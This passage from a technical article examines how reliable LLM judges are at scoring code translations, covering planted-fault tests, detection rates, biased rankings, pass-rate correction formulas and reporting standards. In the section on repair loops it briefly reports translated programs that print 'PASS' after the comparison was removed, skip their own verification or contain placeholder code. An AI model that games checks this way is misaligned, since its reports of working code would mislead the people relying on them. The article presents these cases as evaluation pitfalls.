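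| Llama 3 405B | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random scores | 0.589 | 0.475 | 0.347 |

Fandina, Amram and colleagues describe the alignment of the two real judges as high, but 0.76 looks less impressive when compared with the artificial judges, because random scores get 0.589. Both real judges are a little over halfway from the random scores to the slightly altered expert scores.

The top row also shows how easily the experts' ranking changes. Changing one score in ten by a single point produced a rank error of 0.211, meaning that five of the 15 pairs of models were reversed or tied. This is unsurprising with only 25 programs. A typical model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so its average is uncertain by about 1.4 / √25 = 0.28 points, which is more than the 0.23-point difference the method requires before it treats two models as different.

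The gap of 0.02 between the two real judges is therefore too small to show which is better, and the researchers give no margin of error. SparseAlign can rule out a judge that does little better than chance, but it compares averages for whole models, so a judge could do well even if it makes large errors on individual programs, as long as those errors cancel out.

To use the method on translations, a team could have its experts score 25 COBOL paragraphs, each translated by several models. The experts' individual scores would be at least as useful as the ranking, because the team could check whether the judge accepts the translations that the experts found broken.

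### Planting faults in correct translations

A more direct check is to break a working translation on purpose and see whether the score falls. For example, the tester can take version B of the integer example, which is correct, and replace "int(x / 2)" with "x // 2". This introduces the rounding fault of version A, so the tester knows exactly what is wrong and where.

The test also needs a harmless change, such as a new variable name, because some judges mark down any code that looks edited. Three scores then show what the judge is reacting to:

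| Original | With the fault | With the harmless change | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | noticed the fault |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | missed the fault |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | possibly reacted to the edit |

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on contest programs in C, C++ and Java. The researchers started with 134 correct programs and made 348 copies with one fault each and 207 copies with a harmless change. The faults were a number type that was too small, a wrong comparison at a boundary, a loop that stopped one step early, and a minus in place of a plus. Four judges estimated the probability that each program would pass, and the researchers counted a drop of more than 0.05 as a reaction.

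The last column gives the chance that a judge scores a passing program higher than a failing one, measured on 517 real contest submissions. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | Reacted to the fault | Reacted to the harmless change | Ranking of real submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 12% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 15% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 8% | 0.73 |

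Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never reacted to a harmless change, yet it was the weakest at ranking real submissions. Planted faults therefore don't predict how well a judge will handle programmers' own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to the subtlest fault, a number type that was too small. Its estimate fell by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the others.

The first two columns include only programs that the judge originally rated more likely to pass than fail. GPT-5.2 rejected 75 of the 134 correct programs, so its 78% covers less than half of them. The researchers didn't run the altered programs. Some of the planted faults may not have changed what the program does, which would make the judges look slightly worse than they are.

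The value of this check depends heavily on which faults are planted. To make lower-quality versions for the task of writing COBOL from instructions, Fandina and colleagues planted errors such as "PERFROM" for "PERFORM". Every model except the smallest scored well and the results were close together, probably because errors like these are easy to see. Sun and colleagues object to planted faults in general because the change is often confined to one place, so a model may find it by comparing the text without working out what the program does. Comparing the text is harder when the two programs are in different languages, but a line that looks out of place can still reveal the fault.

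Counting only the faults that a judge finds also rewards judges that report too many issues. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), a study of software design diagrams, found that judges with long lists of possible issues were more likely to include the planted fault, even when many of the other issues were invalid. Someone still has to read a sample of the reported issues to check whether they are valid.

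### Faults that judges overlook in COBOL

In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), Fandina, Farchi and colleagues had a model write 100 COBOL programs, each with several subtle, deliberate errors, and experts confirmed that the errors were there. Four judges from IBM's production system found about 45% to 63% of the errors.

The judges had particular trouble noticing omissions, such as a missing check that a file operation had succeeded. They also missed errors in the order of events, such as using a file before opening it. Both kinds of fault can easily occur in a translation. The source program should make a missing check easier to notice, but these judges had none to compare with.

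The true detection rate may be lower than 45% to 63%, because the researchers didn't count the planted faults. They estimated the total from the issues that either the judge or a rule-based checker had found. Suppose the judge finds 5 issues in a program and the checker finds 6, with 3 in common. The estimated total is 8, and the judge's rate is 63%. If the program has another 4 faults that neither found, the true rate is 5 out of 12, or 42%. (False alarms from the judge push the estimate the other way, since they count as issues it found.)

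Adding the checker's findings to the judge's prompt raised the best result to 74%. Part of that gain is automatic, because the prompt now names some of the faults. The extra information also caused the judges to miss issues, and they reported only about 45% to 70% of those they had found without it. It may be safer to run the judge without the checker's findings and combine the two lists of issues afterwards.

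### Finding a few answers to trust

Planted faults can also show whether a judge's scores match the scale's definitions. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* used a scale that gives working programs 3 to 5 and broken ones 0 to 2. The researchers set a maximum score for each of 45 kinds of change. For example, a program with confusing variable names could still get a 4, but one with a loop that ran a step too far could get at most a 2. They ran tests to confirm which programs worked, and a person then settled the final scores. A similar set of translations would show how often a judge gives broken code a passing score, which REFINE can't measure.

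The starting translations have to be correct so that the planted fault is the only one. A team can get some correct translations without testing its whole system. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) includes a benchmark with 143 pairs of COBOL and Java programs. A team can also generate tests for the COBOL paragraphs in its own code that run without a mainframe, much as Hans and colleagues did. *SEDCoT* converts the COBOL into C with the GnuCOBOL compiler so that it can use an existing test generator for C.

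Sometimes a translation can also be proved correct. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python and passes both to a solver, which either proves them equivalent or returns an input on which they differ. The proof relies on the tool's own representation of the COBOL, so an error in that representation could make a wrong translation look right.

A judge that catches all of 30 planted faults could still miss as many as 10% of faults of that kind, because a judge with a 10% miss rate would catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If it catches all of 100 planted faults, the same reasoning lowers the limit to about 3%.

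Code that depends on CICS or a mainframe database is the hardest to test in this way, and IBM's researchers trust the judge least on it. A team with only a few days of expert time should spend most of it on that code.

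## How should the scores be used and reported?

The harm from a wrong fidelity score depends on how the team uses the score. The error may have almost no effect, or it may lead the team to put a faulty payment program into production.

| Use of the score | Effect of a false acceptance | Effect of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking translators | one translator's average rises slightly | its average falls slightly |
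| Filtering training data | the translator learns from a fault | a good example goes to waste |
| Choosing what a person reviews | nobody looks at a faulty translation | a reviewer reads a sound one |
| Approving code for release | faulty code goes into use | a developer rechecks sound code |

### Ranking translators

Suppose a judge accepts 83% of working translations and 10% of faulty ones. Translator X gets 85% of programs right, and translator Y gets 75% right. The judge then accepts

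X: 0.83 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 72.05%

Y: 0.83 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 64.75%

Both figures are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7.3, but X still comes out ahead. Among 1,000 translations by X, the judge accepted 15 faulty ones and rejected about 145 sound ones. These errors hardly matter to the ranking because they affect both translators in the same way. They matter more when a team is deciding whether to approve a single program, because there is no comparison to offset them.

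The errors also no longer cancel if the judge is more lenient with one translator. If Y writes neat near-copies of the source program and the judge accepts 40% of its faulty ones, Y's acceptance rate rises to 72.25%, just above X's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this outside coding. Two judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but one judge put it 12.7 points lower and the other 11.5. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. A team that ranks translators should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each translator.

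### Selecting and training on the score

Selecting translations by score favours good translations, but also those that the judge overrates. Suppose a team trains its translator on whichever Python version from the integer example scores higher. If the judge misses the rounding fault in version A, version A scores higher and the translator learns the mistake.

Generating more candidates can make this worse. Imagine a program for which half of all attempts are sound and get a 4, because they rearrange the code a little. Of the faulty attempts, 5% fool the judge and get a 5, and the rest score below 4. If the team makes 20 attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a faulty one is

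1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With 50 attempts, the chance is 72%, which is worse than picking an attempt at random. If the team instead picks at random from all attempts that score 4 or more, the chance is about 5%. So using the score as a minimum standard can be safer than picking the highest-scoring attempt.

Repair loops have the same weakness, because they stop at the first version that passes. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) had language models translate scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of programming parallel hardware such as graphics processors. Of 999 translations, 70.1% passed, meaning the program ended normally and didn't print a failure message. DeepSeek V4 Flash then examined the translations and their output under stricter rules, which lowered the pass rate to 58.4%.

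Of the 117 translations that it rejected after they had passed, 31 contained placeholder code, 28 had numerical errors and 25 skipped their own verification. One program only filled its output with zeros. Another printed "PASS" after the translator had removed the comparison that was supposed to justify it. (The study counts every one of these rejections as a real fault, so the true pass rate may be somewhat higher than 58.4%.)

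The simplest protection is to evaluate the final translations with a check that wasn't used to produce them. When Ibrahimzada and colleagues had MatchFixAgent repair faulty translations, they judged the repairs by the projects' original tests or by hand, and ignored the agent's own tests. By these checks, the agent repaired 134 of 265 translations.

### Deciding what a person reviews

An imperfect judge can save reviewers a lot of time. In the example with translator X, the judge rejects about 280 of 1,000 translations, and 135 of those are faulty. Reviewers who read only the rejected translations read about 28% of the translations and see 90% of the faulty ones. Nearly half the programs they read are faulty, compared with about one in seven in a random sample.

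Reviewers can also use confidence to decide what to check first. Shen and colleagues suggest starting with their model's least confident verdicts, and only 57 of the 999 had a confidence below 0.8. But a judge that misinterprets Python's "//" will still give version A a high-confidence verdict. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the translations with high scores, since no other part of this procedure would reveal that kind of error.

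### Tests for behaviour, scores for style

Before releasing translated code, a team should rely on tests, wherever it can run them, to determine whether the code behaves correctly. A graded score is better suited to structure and style, which tests don't measure. A scoring error there also does less harm, because a developer can tidy clumsy but working code later.

TRACTOR is a benchmark for translating C to Rust that MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs for DARPA. In their September 2026 description of it, Okhravi and colleagues list four qualities, roughly in order of importance: correct behaviour, safety, performance and idiomatic style. Tests determine whether behaviour is correct by comparing outputs, error messages, return codes and changes to files.

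When the C standard doesn't define what a program should do, they take "the same behaviour" to mean that the Rust must do what the compiled C program does on the test machine. For now, though, they leave known cases of this kind out of the automatic scoring.

For style, people read the Rust and give it a separate score from 1 to 5 on each of six dimensions:

| Dimension | Question for the reader |
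|---|---|
| Project structure | Would a maintainer recognise this as a normal Rust project? |
| Ownership and data flow | Does the code work with Rust's memory rules or around them? |
| Errors and unsafe code | Does it handle failure well and justify each unsafe operation? |
| Types and abstractions | Do the types prevent misuse? |
| Expression and control flow | Does it read like the work of an experienced Rust developer? |
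| Interface and documentation | Could someone use it without reading the source? |

A score of 1 means the code breaks Rust's conventions, 3 means it applies the common ones correctly, and 5 means it is good enough to teach from. Readers use 2 and 4 for translations that fall in between. Before scoring, they study the C code and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it. They then score independently and note the lines of code that led to each score.

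For example, a good Rust translation of a C program that prints "Hello World" takes three lines. The automatic translator C2Rust produces eleven, which call C's printing function from inside an "unsafe" block. Both versions print the same text, so both would pass the same test, but the C2Rust version would score poorly for readability, syntax and types.

Automatic measures of style are easier to fool. Clippy, a tool that warns about questionable Rust, lets programmers switch off individual warnings, and some translated projects had them switched off in bulk. In another case, a team's translator wrote a safe function, then an unsafe wrapper that did the whole job without calling it. Counting unsafe operations doesn't show whether they were necessary, so someone has to read the code.

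A language model could fill in a rubric like this, but the TRACTOR rubric was written for people, so a team would first have to compare the model's scores with its own reviewers' scores. The rubric also gives higher scores to translations that depart from the structure of the C code, so it can't replace a structure score like the one in the prompt sketched earlier.

### Judges that write and run tests

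Some newer systems combine the two approaches by having a language model write tests and run them. In *BabelCoder* (2025), the model derives test inputs from the source program so that a fault in the translation can't influence them. It then runs the source program to get the expected outputs. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) looks for functions that the existing tests never reach, writes tests for them, and runs those tests in both languages.

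MatchFixAgent runs its own tests before it gives its verdict, and these can reveal faults that a project's tests miss. One Go program counted the characters in a string, but its Rust translation used ".len()", which counts bytes. The translation passed the project's tests because they contained only plain English characters, which take one byte each. MatchFixAgent exposed the fault by testing an emoji, which is one character but four bytes. Across all 24 projects, its tests raised the share of code covered from 89.6% to 98.1%.

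Running tests didn't stop the model from making things up, however. These are the causes of the wrong verdicts among the 145 disagreements that people examined:

| Cause | MatchFixAgent wrong (57) | Existing tool wrong (88) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's claim had no basis | 30 | – |
| No test with the decisive input | 10 | 42 |
| The input can't occur in normal use | 7 | – |
| Too strict a definition of equivalence | 6 | 11 |
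| Values changed when passed between languages | – | 27 |
| Other | 4 | 8 |

A team could accept a verdict with reasonable confidence when MatchFixAgent and an existing tool agree, and send the translation to a reviewer when they disagree. The two disagreed on 27% of the translations where both gave a verdict. When people checked 110 translations on which the two agreed, they upheld 106 of the shared verdicts (96%). Agreement is informative because the main causes of failure were so different, with inadequate tests for the existing tools and wrong reasoning by the model for MatchFixAgent.

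The tests also seem to depend on the analysis done before them. When Ibrahimzada and colleagues removed the six preliminary analyses but kept the test writing, accuracy fell by 39.7%, almost as much as when they removed both. As in the comparison described earlier, the choice of translations exaggerates the drop, but an agent evidently writes better tests when it can use earlier analysis to decide where to look.

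### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's acceptance rate is a poor estimate of how many translations work. In the example with translator X, 850 of 1,000 translations work but the judge accepts only about 720. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses two properties of the judge:

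- *Sensitivity* is the share of working translations that the judge accepts, here 0.83.
- *Specificity* is the share of faulty translations that it rejects, here 0.90.

corrected rate = (observed acceptance + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.7205 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.85

The numerator removes the faulty translations that the judge accepts, and the denominator scales up the rest to account for the working ones it rejects. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero. Such a judge accepts working and faulty code at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about which code works.

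The corrected rate describes the whole batch. How far a team can trust one accepted translation depends on how many of the translations work in the first place:

| | 850 of 1,000 work | 300 of 1,000 work |
|---|---|---|
| Working translations accepted | 705.5 | 249 |
| Faulty translations accepted | 15 | 70 |
| Acceptance rate | 72% | 32% |
| Share of accepted translations that work | 98% | 78% |

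The judge is the same in both columns. If a team finds that 98% of accepted translations of easy programs work and then moves on to hard programs, that figure may no longer hold.

Even 98% correct among accepted translations may be too low for release. About one accepted translation in 48 is faulty, so skipping the review saves money only if a fault costs less than about 48 reviews, assuming a review would have caught it. In the second column, that limit is between 4 and 5 reviews.

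Running tests first helps because it raises the share of working translations among those the judge grades. If tests remove 80% of the 700 faulty translations in the second column, the judge grades 300 working and 140 faulty ones, and 95% of those it accepts will work. The real figure would probably be lower, because faults that tests miss tend to be harder for the judge to detect too.

### How certain is the corrected rate?

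A team rarely knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, so it has to estimate them from a sample of translations that tests or experts have labelled as working or faulty. Suppose it labels 200 other translations by translator X, chosen at random, and finds that 170 work and 30 are faulty. The judge accepts 141 of the working ones (83%) and 3 of the faulty ones (10%).

The sample has to include translations that the judge rejected. If experts check only the accepted ones, they learn how many of those work, but not how many working translations the judge rejected.

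These estimates are uncertain, and the uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b) / f + θ² × a(1 − a) / w] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed acceptance rate among n translations, θ is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity, and b is the specificity. The labelled sample contains w working and f faulty translations. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, and Lee and colleagues add a slight adjustment for small samples. Without that adjustment, the margin in this example is 7.9 percentage points.

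That is wider than the margin the team would get by ignoring the judge and simply counting how many of the 200 labelled translations work:

| Estimate of the share that works | Result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate, uncorrected | 72% | ±2.8 points |
| Corrected with the formula | 85% | ±7.9 points |
| The 200 labels alone | 85% | ±4.9 points |
| Labels and judge combined (PPI++) | 85% | ±4.2 points |

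The uncorrected figure has the smallest margin and is wrong by 13 points. PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference, starts from the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = share working in the labelled sample + λ × (acceptance rate on the 1,000 − acceptance rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ depends on how good the judge is. λ is about 0.46 here and approaches 0 for a useless judge, so a bad judge does little harm. Fiedler found this method the most reliable of those tested.

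The formula does better with an accurate judge. If the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the formula's margin would be 4.3 points, slightly narrower than the margin from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven recent judges was good enough to beat plain human labelling on a benchmark of chatbot answers, although GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on an easier benchmark.

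The formula also works when the labelled sample has a different mix of working and faulty translations from the new batch. A team could reuse 100 working and 100 faulty translations from last year, even though the labels alone would suggest a pass rate of 50%. The correction is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new translations as on the old ones. In Fiedler's biology example, applying one set of error rates to both models widened the incorrect gap between them from 12.7 points to 33.

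A team that plans to approve code by score should add known faulty translations to the sample it would use to estimate a pass rate, because a larger number of them gives a more precise false acceptance rate. If 3 of 30 faulty translations are accepted, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If 10 of 100 are accepted, the range is about 5% to 18%.

The same correction works for all five scores, but it needs a table of 25 probabilities, such as the chance that a translation deserving a 3 gets a 4, and enough labelled examples at each level to estimate them. For most teams, choosing a threshold and correcting the pass rate is simpler.

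### What a report should state

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets out what researchers should disclose when they use a model, including as a judge. It cites a survey of 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Eighteen of these used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of those had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

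The guidelines, which the group of 22 researchers last revised in June 2026, require studies to report their date, the exact model version, and every chosen setting that affects the output. The date matters because providers can change a commercial model without changing its name. Researchers must also publish the full prompt, including the judge's criteria, scale and any examples. They should share logs of prompts and answers, compare the model's output with human judgment, and include an open model, which others can rerun later with the same weights.

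Under Fiedler's checklist, a report should also state whether and how the result was corrected, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and confidence intervals, along with which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. A report that compares two translators should give the judge's error rates on each one's output.

Applied to a fidelity score, a complete report could look like this, with invented figures that continue the example:

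| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | 1,000 COBOL paragraphs translated into Java by translator X |
| Judge | full model name and version, with the dates of the runs |
| Settings | temperature 0, medium reasoning effort |
| Prompt | full text in the appendix, including the rubric |
| Runs | three per translation, with the levels in a different order each time; the median counts |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 120, 60, 100, 260, 460 |
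| Threshold | 4 or more counts as accepted |
| Labelled sample | 200 random translations, checked with tests and by two developers |
| Agreement | accepted 141 of 170 working and 3 of 30 faulty translations |
| Result | 72% accepted; estimated 85% working, ±4.2 points (PPI++) |

The report should include the distribution of scores because an average alone can hide broken programs. The distribution also lets readers see the effect of a stricter threshold. For example, accepting only fives would cut the acceptance rate from 72% to 46%.

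The team should choose the threshold before measuring the error rates, or choose it on one half of the labelled sample and measure the error rates on the other half. If it tries several thresholds on the same 200 translations and reports the best result, some of the apparent accuracy will be luck. The team needs to repeat the measurement whenever the judge, the prompt or the translator changes, since any of these changes can alter the error rates.
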